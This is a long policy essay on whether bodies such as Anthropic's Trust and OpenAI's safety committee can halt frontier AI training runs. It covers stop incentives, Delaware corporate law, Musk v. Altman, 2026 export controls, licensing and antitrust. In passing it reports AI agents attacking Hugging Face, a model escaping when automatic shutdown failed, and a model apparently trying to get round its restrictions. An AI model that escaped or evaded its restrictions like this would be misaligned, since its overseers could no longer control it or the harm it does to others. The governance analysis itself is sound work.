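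However, a founder who shares the trustees' aims may still disagree with them. Amodei has also argued that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. A founder who believes this could oppose the trustees for the sake of the mission, and might be harder to persuade than one who only wanted money.

Investors, too, might accept a stop if the danger was real. Fried and Reiter doubt that a large majority of Anthropic's stockholders would have dismissed the trustees for protecting humanity from an actual threat. They think fear of public criticism or government intervention would have restrained the stockholders even if they had wanted to. But stockholders would have to recognise the threat, and if test results were ambiguous, those with money at stake could honestly believe that the trustees were overreacting.

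The best reply is that most stops need not be permanent. A two-month delay would cost investors far less than a ban, and few engineers would change employers over it. Suppose the committee values a lasting ban at 10, a delay that holds at 6, allowing the run at 4, and a stop that fails at 0. If it thinks a delay has a 90% chance of holding and a ban only a 30% chance, ordering the delay is worth 5.4 and ordering the ban is worth 3. The committee should then choose the delay, even though it would prefer a ban that lasted. But a delay helps only if the company can use the time to make the model safer.

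### Making a stop worth obeying

A body can make a stop more likely to last by publishing in advance which test results will halt a run. Staff and investors are then less likely to see a halt as a quarrel with the chief executive, and those who could not accept one can work or invest elsewhere. Published rules also make it easier for employees to predict that their colleagues will comply. But a company can withdraw a rule when it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment, so the body, not management, would have to control the rule.

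Tying pay to safety can also help. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers performance share units, which give an employee more or fewer shares, usually after three years, depending on whether the company meets certain goals. An AI company could make safety one of those goals. The chapter suggests having an outside body resembling Anthropic's Trust measure it, since a board that had drifted from its mission might be too generous. Three years may also be too short, because some dangers could take a decade to appear, but few people would accept a job that made them wait ten years for their pay.

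A company could protect pay against a stop more directly. It could promise to keep vesting employees' shares during a pause and to issue extra ones if the price fell. After a 20% fall, an employee would need 25% more shares to hold the same value. The extra shares would dilute other stockholders, and the promise would not cover shares that employees already own, which may be most of their wealth. But it would remove one immediate reason to leave, especially for newer staff.

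The chapter also describes two unusual kinds of debt. A company would not have to repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" if it met its social goals. "FLY paper" is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, reducing everyone else's stake. Either would cost stockholders money if the company drifted from its mission, and the company could use the money it borrowed to pay staff in cash instead of shares. According to the chapter, too few investors would probably buy such debt, and Anthropic's funding needs have since grown so large that this problem seems decisive.

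None of these measures stops a rival from continuing. An agreement among developers could, if each could check that the others were keeping it. In the model, cutting the chance that a rival continues from 75% to 25% lowers the probability of success the committee needs from 84% to 48%. The companies' leaders say they dislike the present competition. Altman called it a "race dynamic in the fog of war", according to NPR, and said it was a time for more caution. But antitrust law may restrict what competitors can agree to, and a developer that refused to join would gain from the others' restraint.

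### The promise to stop and assist

In its charter, OpenAI takes a more radical approach to rivals, promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to assist it instead. The charter leaves the details to individual agreements but suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

In the model, a rival ruins the stop by hiring the team. Under the charter's promise, the team would deliberately join a rival that OpenAI trusted to be careful. Engineers could keep doing work they valued, and the two companies would no longer be racing each other. A committee might then value the stop much closer to 10 than to 3.

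However, the promise applies only when another project is ahead, so it would not cover the most likely emergency, in which OpenAI's own model fails a safety test. OpenAI would also have to judge that a competitor was both close to AGI and careful enough, and its managers have a strong incentive to conclude that the competitor did not qualify.

Stockholders are the other obstacle, because they would receive nothing for helping a competitor unless the agreement gave them a share in the competitor's success. Such an agreement would look like a merger of two of the world's leading AI companies, which competition authorities might oppose. OpenAI could make its promise to help more credible by specifying, before any emergency, who decides when the promise takes effect and what its staff and investors would receive.

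## Who can enforce these bodies' duties in court

Somebody may want to sue a board's directors for letting a training run continue if the model does serious damage, and investors may want to sue them for stopping a run if the company loses billions. Who has the right to bring such a case, which lawyers call standing, depends on whether the body is the board of a public benefit corporation, a nonprofit or a purpose trust.

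### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both PBCs, so their directors must weigh the public's interests as well as stockholders' returns. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public purpose or is affected by the company's conduct. A family harmed by an AI model could try to sue the company for the injury, but only stockholders can ask a judge to rule that the directors struck the wrong balance.

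Stockholders can sue under section 367 only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. Open Casebook notes that stockholders of ordinary Delaware corporations face no such minimum when they sue on the company's behalf.

Anthropic's listing therefore greatly increased the number of people who can sue its directors over the balance. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of the company is worth $30 billion, and very few investors own that much. Many employees probably own $2 million worth, and a hundred campaigners with $20,000 each could reach the $2 million threshold together. OpenAI has not listed its shares, and 2% of it would cost about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation owns enough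 to sue, but most of its directors also sit on the board they would be suing.

A stockholder can sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, with any damages going to the company. The stockholder must generally have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision, so campaigners would have to buy shares beforehand. The stockholder must also ask the board to bring the case itself, or show that too many directors could not consider the request impartially.

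A stockholder who gets past these obstacles still has to overcome a standard for balancing decisions that is generous to directors, and may win very little. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Section 365 does not treat a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. Owning the company's stock does not usually count as a conflict. A director with a large holding of Anthropic shares could therefore vote to continue a dangerous training run, balance the interests badly, and owe no damages.

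It is also hard to prove that directors neglected the public because, as ABC News observes, a public benefit is much harder to measure than profit. At least every two years, a PBC must tell its stockholders what objectives it has set for its public purpose and how far it has met them. Stockholders can compare these reports with the board's decisions, but the board chooses the objectives and the measures.

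### How judges treat directors' decisions

Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The person suing has to rebut this with facts, for example that a director stood to gain personally. If they succeed, the directors usually have to prove that their decision was fair to the company. Courts defer to directors partly because a decision that turned out badly can look foolish in hindsight, and directors who expected to be judged that way would avoid sensible risks.

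The rule protects directors' decisions, including a decision to do nothing, but it does not protect directors who never considered the matter. Delaware law addresses that failure through a duty to monitor, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about a health care company that federal prosecutors had accused of paying doctors for referring patients. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting to them whether the company is obeying the law.

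In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said directors breach their duty of oversight if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore its warnings. Either is bad faith, so a charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages.

Most Caremark claims fail because directors can usually point to some committee or report. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A stockholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

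Model safety is about as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. A board with no regular way to hear about dangerous test results would be in a weak position if stockholders sued after an accident. OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees, so a stockholder of either would probably have to prove that directors knew of a danger and ignored it.

Directors' Caremark duty to monitor their company mainly concerns lawbreaking. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have seen the danger in subprime mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is different from ignoring illegal conduct. No federal statute forbids a company to train a dangerous model, but California can fine a developer for breaking its published safety framework, and breaking into another company's computers is illegal almost everywhere. OpenAI's directors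 could hardly treat another escape as an ordinary business risk after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Each new AI safety law gives directors more to monitor, and so makes a Caremark claim easier to bring, even if it gives no one a veto.

### A lawsuit over a training run

Suppose again that a test on day 10 of a training run suggests that the model is trying to get around its restrictions. The directors' legal risk depends mostly on how they respond.

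| What the directors do | Who might sue | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Study the results and stop the run | Investors who lost money | Directors win |
| Study the results and let the run continue | Stockholders, after an accident | Directors win |
| Stop the run without looking at the results | Investors who lost money | A judge might cancel the order, but directors probably pay nothing |
| Stop the run to help a rival in which they own shares | Investors who lost money | Directors must prove the decision was fair |
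| Have no system for hearing about such results | Stockholders, after an accident | The claim may go ahead if the danger involved breaking the law |
| Learn that the model is breaking into other companies' computers, and ignore it | Stockholders, after an accident | Directors are in serious trouble |

The first two rows have the same result because judges review how directors reach a decision and leave the decision itself to them. The first Delaware ruling on PBC directors' balancing duty, in July 2026, also favored the directors. A board that fears lawsuits has good reason to question the engineers, consult an outside expert and document its thinking, but little legal reason to prefer stopping the run.

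The duty to monitor gives directors some incentive to stop a training run, since nobody can accuse them of ignoring a danger if they halted the run because of it. The incentive is weak because lawsuits over this duty (Caremark cases) usually follow a disaster, and directors pay, if at all, years later and often through their insurers.

Investors would find it even harder to challenge a safety decision in court at OpenAI, because its directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests when making one. The same rule could help a stockholder who thinks the directors let a training run continue for financial reasons, but the stockholder would need evidence of their motives, such as minutes or private messages.

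A court is not well placed to stop the run itself either. The Court of Chancery can hear urgent cases within weeks and order a temporary halt, but somebody with standing would first have to find out about the test. At Anthropic or OpenAI, the people who know are mostly employees. A judge would also hesitate to overrule an informed board on a technical question.

### What the attorneys general could do

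The OpenAI Foundation has no stockholders, and members of the public cannot sue to enforce its mission merely because that mission is to benefit humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents them instead. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere (California Attorney General, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025).

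California could sue OpenAI for breaking the memorandum, under which disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. If OpenAI released a model that its safety committee had halted, the state could ask a judge to order the company to withdraw the model and respect the committee's authority. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach. It states that California relied on the information OpenAI supplied, so the state might be able to challenge the restructuring itself if that information included a serious falsehood. Few judges would want to undo the restructuring after investors had put in more than $100 billion, but the threat could still help the state in a negotiation.

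Both attorneys general can also act under general charity law. Not For Private Gain argues that, in principle, they could intervene if the committee failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission. This is the closest the law comes to forcing one of these bodies to use its veto. The commercial motive matters because courts generally respect the honest judgment of nonprofit directors too, so a state would have trouble winning against committee members who had read the test results and sincerely thought the model safe enough.

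A failure to stop training would be even harder to challenge, because the memorandum does not clearly give the committee the power to stop it. The state could argue that the Foundation's directors should have replaced the company's directors, but the training run would probably finish before the dispute was resolved.

The attorneys general would also need to know what had happened. The memorandum requires senior company staff to be available to meet California's office every quarter, or more often if necessary, and some of the Foundation's directors to be available twice a year. The Foundation must pay for the state's outside experts when they review certain transactions, such as a change of control. It does not have to pay for experts to examine a dangerous model, so California would have to pay for them itself or rely on what OpenAI told it.

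They have at least said they are willing to act. According to MLex, they told OpenAI's board that the demands of its charitable mission would be "required and enforced by our respective offices". But both are elected officials with many other duties, and a successor might be less interested.

OpenAI's safety committee faces more legal risk from approving a model corruptly than from honestly refusing one. If it stopped a profitable model, an attorney general would have little reason to object unless the decision betrayed the mission. Investors cannot enforce the charity's purpose, and the company's directors could answer them by citing the rule against considering investors' profits.

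### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit tested whether a private person, rather than an attorney general, could enforce OpenAI's charitable duties. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and he argued that he gave it on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court on claims including breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment. He also accused Microsoft of helping them breach their duties.

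In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's lawsuit continued. But Fortune (2025) reported that she was inclined to block it if Musk's donations had created a trust. Without a trust, he would have no standing to challenge it.

OpenAI argued that a donor could not enforce a charitable trust in any case. The judge rejected this argument in January 2026, for reasons given in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Before 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court also allowed people with a "sufficient special interest" to sue, partly because leaving enforcement to one official had caused practical problems. It did not allow the general public to sue, because it wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. In 2005 a California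 appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the University of California, Los Angeles had failed to fill with a qualified person.

Gonzalez Rogers treated Musk like that donor. She did not think it mattered that he had given much of the money through intermediary funds, which legally owned it before OpenAI did. She also held that he could use California law against a Delaware nonprofit, because OpenAI had its main operations and charitable assets there. Her reasoning could help other large donors, but it would not help a customer or a researcher who was merely alarmed. State courts also don't have to follow a federal trial judge's reading of their law.

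The trial lasted three weeks. Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and award up to $134 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft.

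The time limits on Musk's claims started when he discovered the alleged wrong, or should have. The limit for fraud was three years, so his fraud claim was too late if that happened before August 2021. Altman had sent him proposed terms for a for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk responded that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how much it was moving out of the nonprofit. He said he understood this only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public, but the jury did not accept his account.

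The jury answered only the questions about timing, so nobody decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. "There's no finding on breach of charitable trust," Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He will probably struggle to win it, because the judge said that substantial evidence supported the jury, Fortune (2026) reported, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, the law professor Shubha Ghosh also thought a successful challenge unlikely, since deadlines are usually clear rules. The court does not seem to have ruled on the appeal by early December.

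Deadlines for suing are particularly awkward for outsiders when an organization drifts from its mission gradually. A donor who sues at the first sign of drift has little evidence, but waiting for proof may mean missing the deadline. Even with the resources of the world's richest man, Musk's case took 21 months to reach a verdict, far longer than a training run. He sought money and new leadership, so even a complete victory would not have stopped OpenAI from training a particular model.

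### Who can enforce Anthropic's Trust

No attorney general has a comparable role at Anthropic, because its Trust is not a charity. Delaware's purpose trust statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, instead provides for an "enforcer". The trust agreement can name one, and the Court of Chancery can appoint one if it doesn't. Only someone with more than "a general public interest" in the trust's purpose may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. The agreement can further restrict who can sue by giving one person the exclusive right to do so.

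At Anthropic, the company and some long-standing stockholders can enforce the Trust. Morley and colleagues did not say how large a stake those stockholders need, how long they must have held it, or whether anybody else can sue.

The company and its stockholders are badly placed to sue the trustees for being too timid. The company's board would normally decide whether to sue, and the trustees elect most of that board. Stockholders would lose money if a model did enormous damage, but they would also lose money if work on it stopped, and that loss is easier to foresee.

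Stockholders who sued the trustees for choosing cautious directors would probably lose. The Trust's purpose includes Anthropic's public mission as well as profit, and judges generally defer to trustees unless they abuse their discretion. Any order to stop building a model would also have come from the directors, not the trustees. Trustees who neglected a plain duty would be more vulnerable. For example, a stockholder worried about safety might argue that they had left a board seat empty for an unreasonable time. A judge could assess that claim without deciding whether any model was dangerous.

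### Whether the law forces a veto

The law lets these bodies stop a training run to the extent their founding documents allow, and it protects members who do so honestly and after studying the evidence. It very rarely requires them to stop one. Directors who knowingly ignore lawbreaking risk paying damages, and an attorney general could take legal action against OpenAI's committee if it approved a dangerous release for money. It is more likely that informed people will disagree about an ambiguous test, and the law then leaves the decision to these bodies.

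Under Section 365, founders could write a PBC's charter to treat a failure to balance public and shareholder interests as bad faith, which would expose directors to damages. That liability might deter good candidates from serving and make directors stop too many training runs out of fear. Anthropic could also give an independent safety organisation the right to enforce the Trust. Unlike the company or its investors, that organisation would not lose money if suing passive trustees made them more willing to act. It would still need a right to information to learn about a dangerous run before the public did.

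## Private vetoes compared with state licensing and management control

The law leaves most decisions about training runs to AI companies and the bodies they have set up. Legislators could take over those decisions by requiring a licence, or leave them to management and rely on competition, reputation and lawsuits to restrain it.

| | Private veto | State licensing | Management control |
|---|---|---|---|
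| Expertise | A few part-time members | Government testers | The people who built the model |
| Speed | Days or weeks | Days in an emergency, but months or years to write rules | Minutes |
| Information | What the company sends or has agreed to provide | What the law lets officials demand | Whatever staff report |
| Independence from profit | Partial | High, though politics intrudes | Low |
| Developers covered | One | All within the state's reach | One |
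| Accountability to the public | Slight, though two attorneys general oversee OpenAI's nonprofit | Elections, legislatures and courts | Customers and lawsuits |
| Enforcement | Contracts and the power to replace directors | Fines, court orders and prosecution | Orders to employees |

A private veto is appealing as a compromise, though it does not rank first in any row of the table. The people who hold it are usually closer to the work than officials and less eager for revenue than managers. Its value depends partly on what a government can already do without a licensing law, and in the summer of 2026 the American government did a good deal without one.

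### The government's limits on releases in 2026

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the Trump administration's treatment of frontier models as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its rules, so outsiders did not know who could read them, which models they covered, or whether developers could still share models with foreign governments.

The system began with an executive order on 2 June that called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most capable models. The order expressly declined to authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, from the Center for American Progress.

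A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

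The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic trained a new filter anyway, and it blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

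Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before an American model's release. On 26 June OpenAI launched the model to about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The broad release followed on 9 July, after the administration approved it. OpenAI complied but objected that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default".

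OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its best product overnight. The Center for American Progress reasonably treats that loss as an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with rather different politics, also concludes that the voluntary programme was really involuntary.

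Both interventions concerned access to finished models, and neither stopped a training run, although the Anthropic directive also barred the company's own foreign employees. The government might be able to apply the same restriction to a model still in training, since many AI researchers in the United States are foreign. That would be a strange way to regulate safety, because American staff could continue the same dangerous run.

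The legal basis for anything broader looks weak. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute. Export controls have a statutory basis, but a company that could verify its users' nationality might have kept Fable available to Americans.

### The case for a private veto

Supporters of a private veto argue that it can operate before legislation exists, and that the people who hold it see confidential evidence and have less to gain from a model than managers do.

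Anthropic justified its Trust partly by saying that AI was outpacing the law. That premise looked stronger before June 2026, when officials removed Fable from the market three days after its release without waiting for a new statute. OpenAI's safety committee has imposed two formal delays but has done nothing as drastic in public. The premise still holds for training, because there is no public case of the American government halting a training run, and it is doubtful that existing law would let it do so on safety grounds. OpenAI could explicitly give its committee the power to halt training runs by amending a contract.

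Managers may speak more freely to trustees than to a regulator, who could fine the company or use the information against it in another dispute. But officials are gaining more access to confidential evidence. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with staff and computing power to help test them. A government tester who has spent two weeks with a model may know more about it than a trustee who has read a summary. The trustees' remaining advantage is that they can ask about a model when it is still half-trained, while Anthropic's promise to the government concerns models approaching release.

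The third premise is that trustees and committee members are less exposed to profit. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, doubts that they are insulated enough at OpenAI, where most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. She told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kevin Frazier, the law professor who examined Anthropic's prospectus, called the choice of its five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

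A defender of private vetoes can reply that a private body only has to be more independent than management, and a trustee with no shares usually is. But officials don't own shares in the company either, so this is no reason to prefer a private veto to state licensing. To prefer the veto, one would have to believe that politics distorts officials' judgment more than friendship and ambition distort trustees', and the events of June made that easier to believe.

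### The case for licensing

The best argument for licensing is that it can cover every developer. If all of them need permission, a competitor cannot simply take over the work when one company stops, and that company's engineers cannot take a forbidden project to another firm. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other organisations asked the Senate to have the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards.

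An American licence would not bind a Chinese laboratory. The Center for American Progress judges that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, so delaying all three by two months would probably leave them in front. If the delay were longer than their lead, the United States would need a treaty or would have to accept coming second.

Licensing also seems more accountable, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's trustees, though they cannot judge a licensing system whose rules are secret. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the action against Fable was partly revenge, since Anthropic had been feuding with the administration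 over military uses of its models. This is unproven, and the Amazon report gave officials at least some technical reason to act. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues more generally that an official who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may output.

Supporters of licensing reply that these faults come from licensing without a statute. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to permit temporary restrictions on a model, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. While protesting against the June directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes adding free-speech protections to any licensing of model weights,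 the numbers that make up a trained model, though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

Such safeguards would help a company that was prepared to sue, but one waiting to release a model worth billions might prefer to give the official what he wants. Trustees have less opportunity for this kind of abuse because they deal with one company and do not face re-election.

A state can fine a company, obtain a court order against it and prosecute its executives, whereas a private body mostly depends on contracts and cooperation. But the state's powers are useful only if its officials can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. If Anthropic's tests were right, the government recalled Fable over abilities that cheaper models already had. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but it reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that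 its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* observed that the June order put the Treasury in charge of a new cybersecurity clearinghouse and gave the agencies with most of the technical expertise only a consulting role.

Governments can acquire expertise, as drug regulators did. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the same order began a workable system by calling for a government benchmark for determining when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The rest will take time to build. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. That is enough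 time for a company to complete six consecutive 90-day training runs.

Companies will also try to shape the law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. A weak licensing law could therefore be worse than none, particularly if it displaced stronger state laws.

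A licence to release a model, like a veto over releases, does not stop a company from building one. American drug law regulates trials as well as sales. A company must notify the Food and Drug Administration before it first tests a new drug on people, and the agency can put the trial on hold. An AI law could treat large training runs in the same way. In response to the June order, IAPS, an AI policy think tank, recommended that the National Security Agency also consider models that companies never intend to release.

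### The case for leaving it to management

Managers know most about their models and can stop a training run within minutes, so every other arrangement relies on them. But knowing about a danger does not oblige anyone to act on it, and staff can be slow to pool what they know. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff took about eight weeks to do so. Defenders of management can fairly reply that a regulator would have taken longer.

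A second argument is that managers already have reason to be careful, since a disaster would ruin their company. But a company can lose only what it owns, and the harm to the public could be far greater. A law could narrow this difference without creating a regulator or a trust. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. If OpenAI had to pay for the damage its agents caused, its managers would have a financial reason to pause a suspicious test. Liability works best for harms on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. It adds little deterrence against a catastrophe that would kill millions of people, because no company could pay for the damage.

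The third argument is managers' record. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, and Google held back Gemini 4 Argon a month later. No outside body publicly ordered either decision, so both are evidence that managers will sometimes give up money for safety. But in July 2026 senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They wanted the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. If the signatories are right about the pressure, managers' freedom to stop is worth less than it appears, and the obvious remedy is for the companies to stop together.

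### Agreements to slow down

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price fixing is the best-known example, but competitors can also harm customers by agreeing to lower the quality of their products or delay releasing them.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Huamani, they alleged that the companies had agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

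The subscribers still have to prove an agreement. Companies may lawfully do the same thing at the same time if each decides for itself, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel conduct alone is not enough to sustain such a lawsuit. Four executives praising an idea on the same day is suggestive, but it does not show that they committed to delaying particular models.

If developers had an agreement, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a professional society that had banned engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that they should take such arguments to Congress. Developers would have a better case for sharing test methods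 or warning one another about a vulnerability, because neither requires anyone to sell less.

Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The government looks unlikely to grant the waiver. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, and President Trump rejected the executives' calls for regulation.

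The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, so OpenAI's safety committee can halt an OpenAI model without any antitrust risk. The risk begins if the committee first obtains a promise from Anthropic's trustees that Anthropic will delay Claude too. But the halt might be worthwhile only with that promise, because the committee has no authority over Anthropic.

Putting the same people on both bodies would not get around this. The Clayton Act generally prohibits anyone from serving as a director of two large competing corporations, and trustees who coordinated the two companies' releases could create an unlawful agreement even if they were not directors. A committee could announce that it would approve a pause if competitors also paused, but a regulator might regard that as an invitation to collude.

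Unlike the committees, a government can require all developers to slow down, without any agreement among them. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to such a federal requirement. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI require developers to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. The subscribers' lawyers also accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, so the executives can lobby together for a limit they may not be able to agree on among themselves.

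### Laws that would strengthen private bodies

Legislators can combine these arrangements. A law could strengthen private bodies and regulate directly what lies beyond their authority. California's frontier AI law (SB 53), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the American bills of late 2026 contain some elements of this approach.

| Measure | SB 53 | EU code of practice | Federal bills |
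|---|---|---|---|
| Independent body in the company | Developers must describe their internal governance | A supervisory board or another suitable independent body oversees the largest risks | MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on outside verification organisations |
| Reports to a regulator | Serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | A report on each covered model before release, and serious incidents | Incident reports in the original FRONTIER Act |
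| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who work on the gravest risks | A promise not to retaliate | A separate bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, introduced in 2025 |
| Government evaluators inside companies | No | No | SAFE |
| State power to block a model | No | Not in the code, but in the AI Act behind it | All three main bills |

None of these would clearly require a company to give an independent body a veto. The EU code comes closest, but a supervisory board can oversee risk without the right to forbid a training run. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. A stronger law would specify that the body can stop training as well as release, that management cannot dismiss its members, and that it has its own staff. It would also let smaller developers share such a body, perhaps by hiring an outside one.

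Such a law might produce bodies that exist only to satisfy it, because a company required to find five independent people can choose five who are agreeable. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) therefore favours independent monitors inside every AI company who evaluate and report risks. Schiff's MONITOR Act would reinforce outside verification with government approval of releases. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has also moved towards outside checks, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

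A duty to report decisions would be a small burden and would probably do more. SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, but a committee's refusal to approve a model does not count as one. If companies had to send a regulator every formal request for a delay, in confidence and with their response, the regulator would know whether OpenAI's committee has ever held back a model that management badly wanted. Executives might respond by keeping disagreements informal, so the duty should also cover any release or restart that went ahead over a committee member's written objection.

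Members who refuse need protection too. Delaware law shields them from damages but not from replacement, and neither SB 53 nor the EU code deals with this. Financial regulation suggests a modest remedy. A listed American company that dismisses its auditor must announce it within days and disclose any serious disagreement over the accounts. A similar rule for safety committees would not stop a company from replacing a member, but it would make it embarrassing to remove one who had refused.

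SB 53's whistleblower protection may be its most useful provision for a private body. Large developers must give staff who handle catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report them, and must generally pass the reports to the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. A warning can therefore reach the board without a manager's approval. But many training runs last only about a quarter, and the duty does not expressly extend to a trust or a committee of a separate nonprofit. A simple amendment could add those bodies and shorten the interval to a few days. It might also reassure OpenAI's remaining safety researchers after the dismissals of October 2026.

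Government evaluators would help with the shortage of expertise. The SAFE AI Act would place them inside companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, but moves them between plants because inspectors who work alongside the engineers may come to share their views. The evaluators would be most useful to a private body if they had to send their results to it and the regulator at the same time. A committee could then act on a bad result within a day, while the regulator made sure that competitors with the same problem also stopped.

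Any of these bodies also needs a shutdown mechanism that works. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Developers can't assume they have this ability, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when a model escaped in September 2026. The bill would be more useful to a committee if it also required regular tests on real training runs, on dates the committee chooses.
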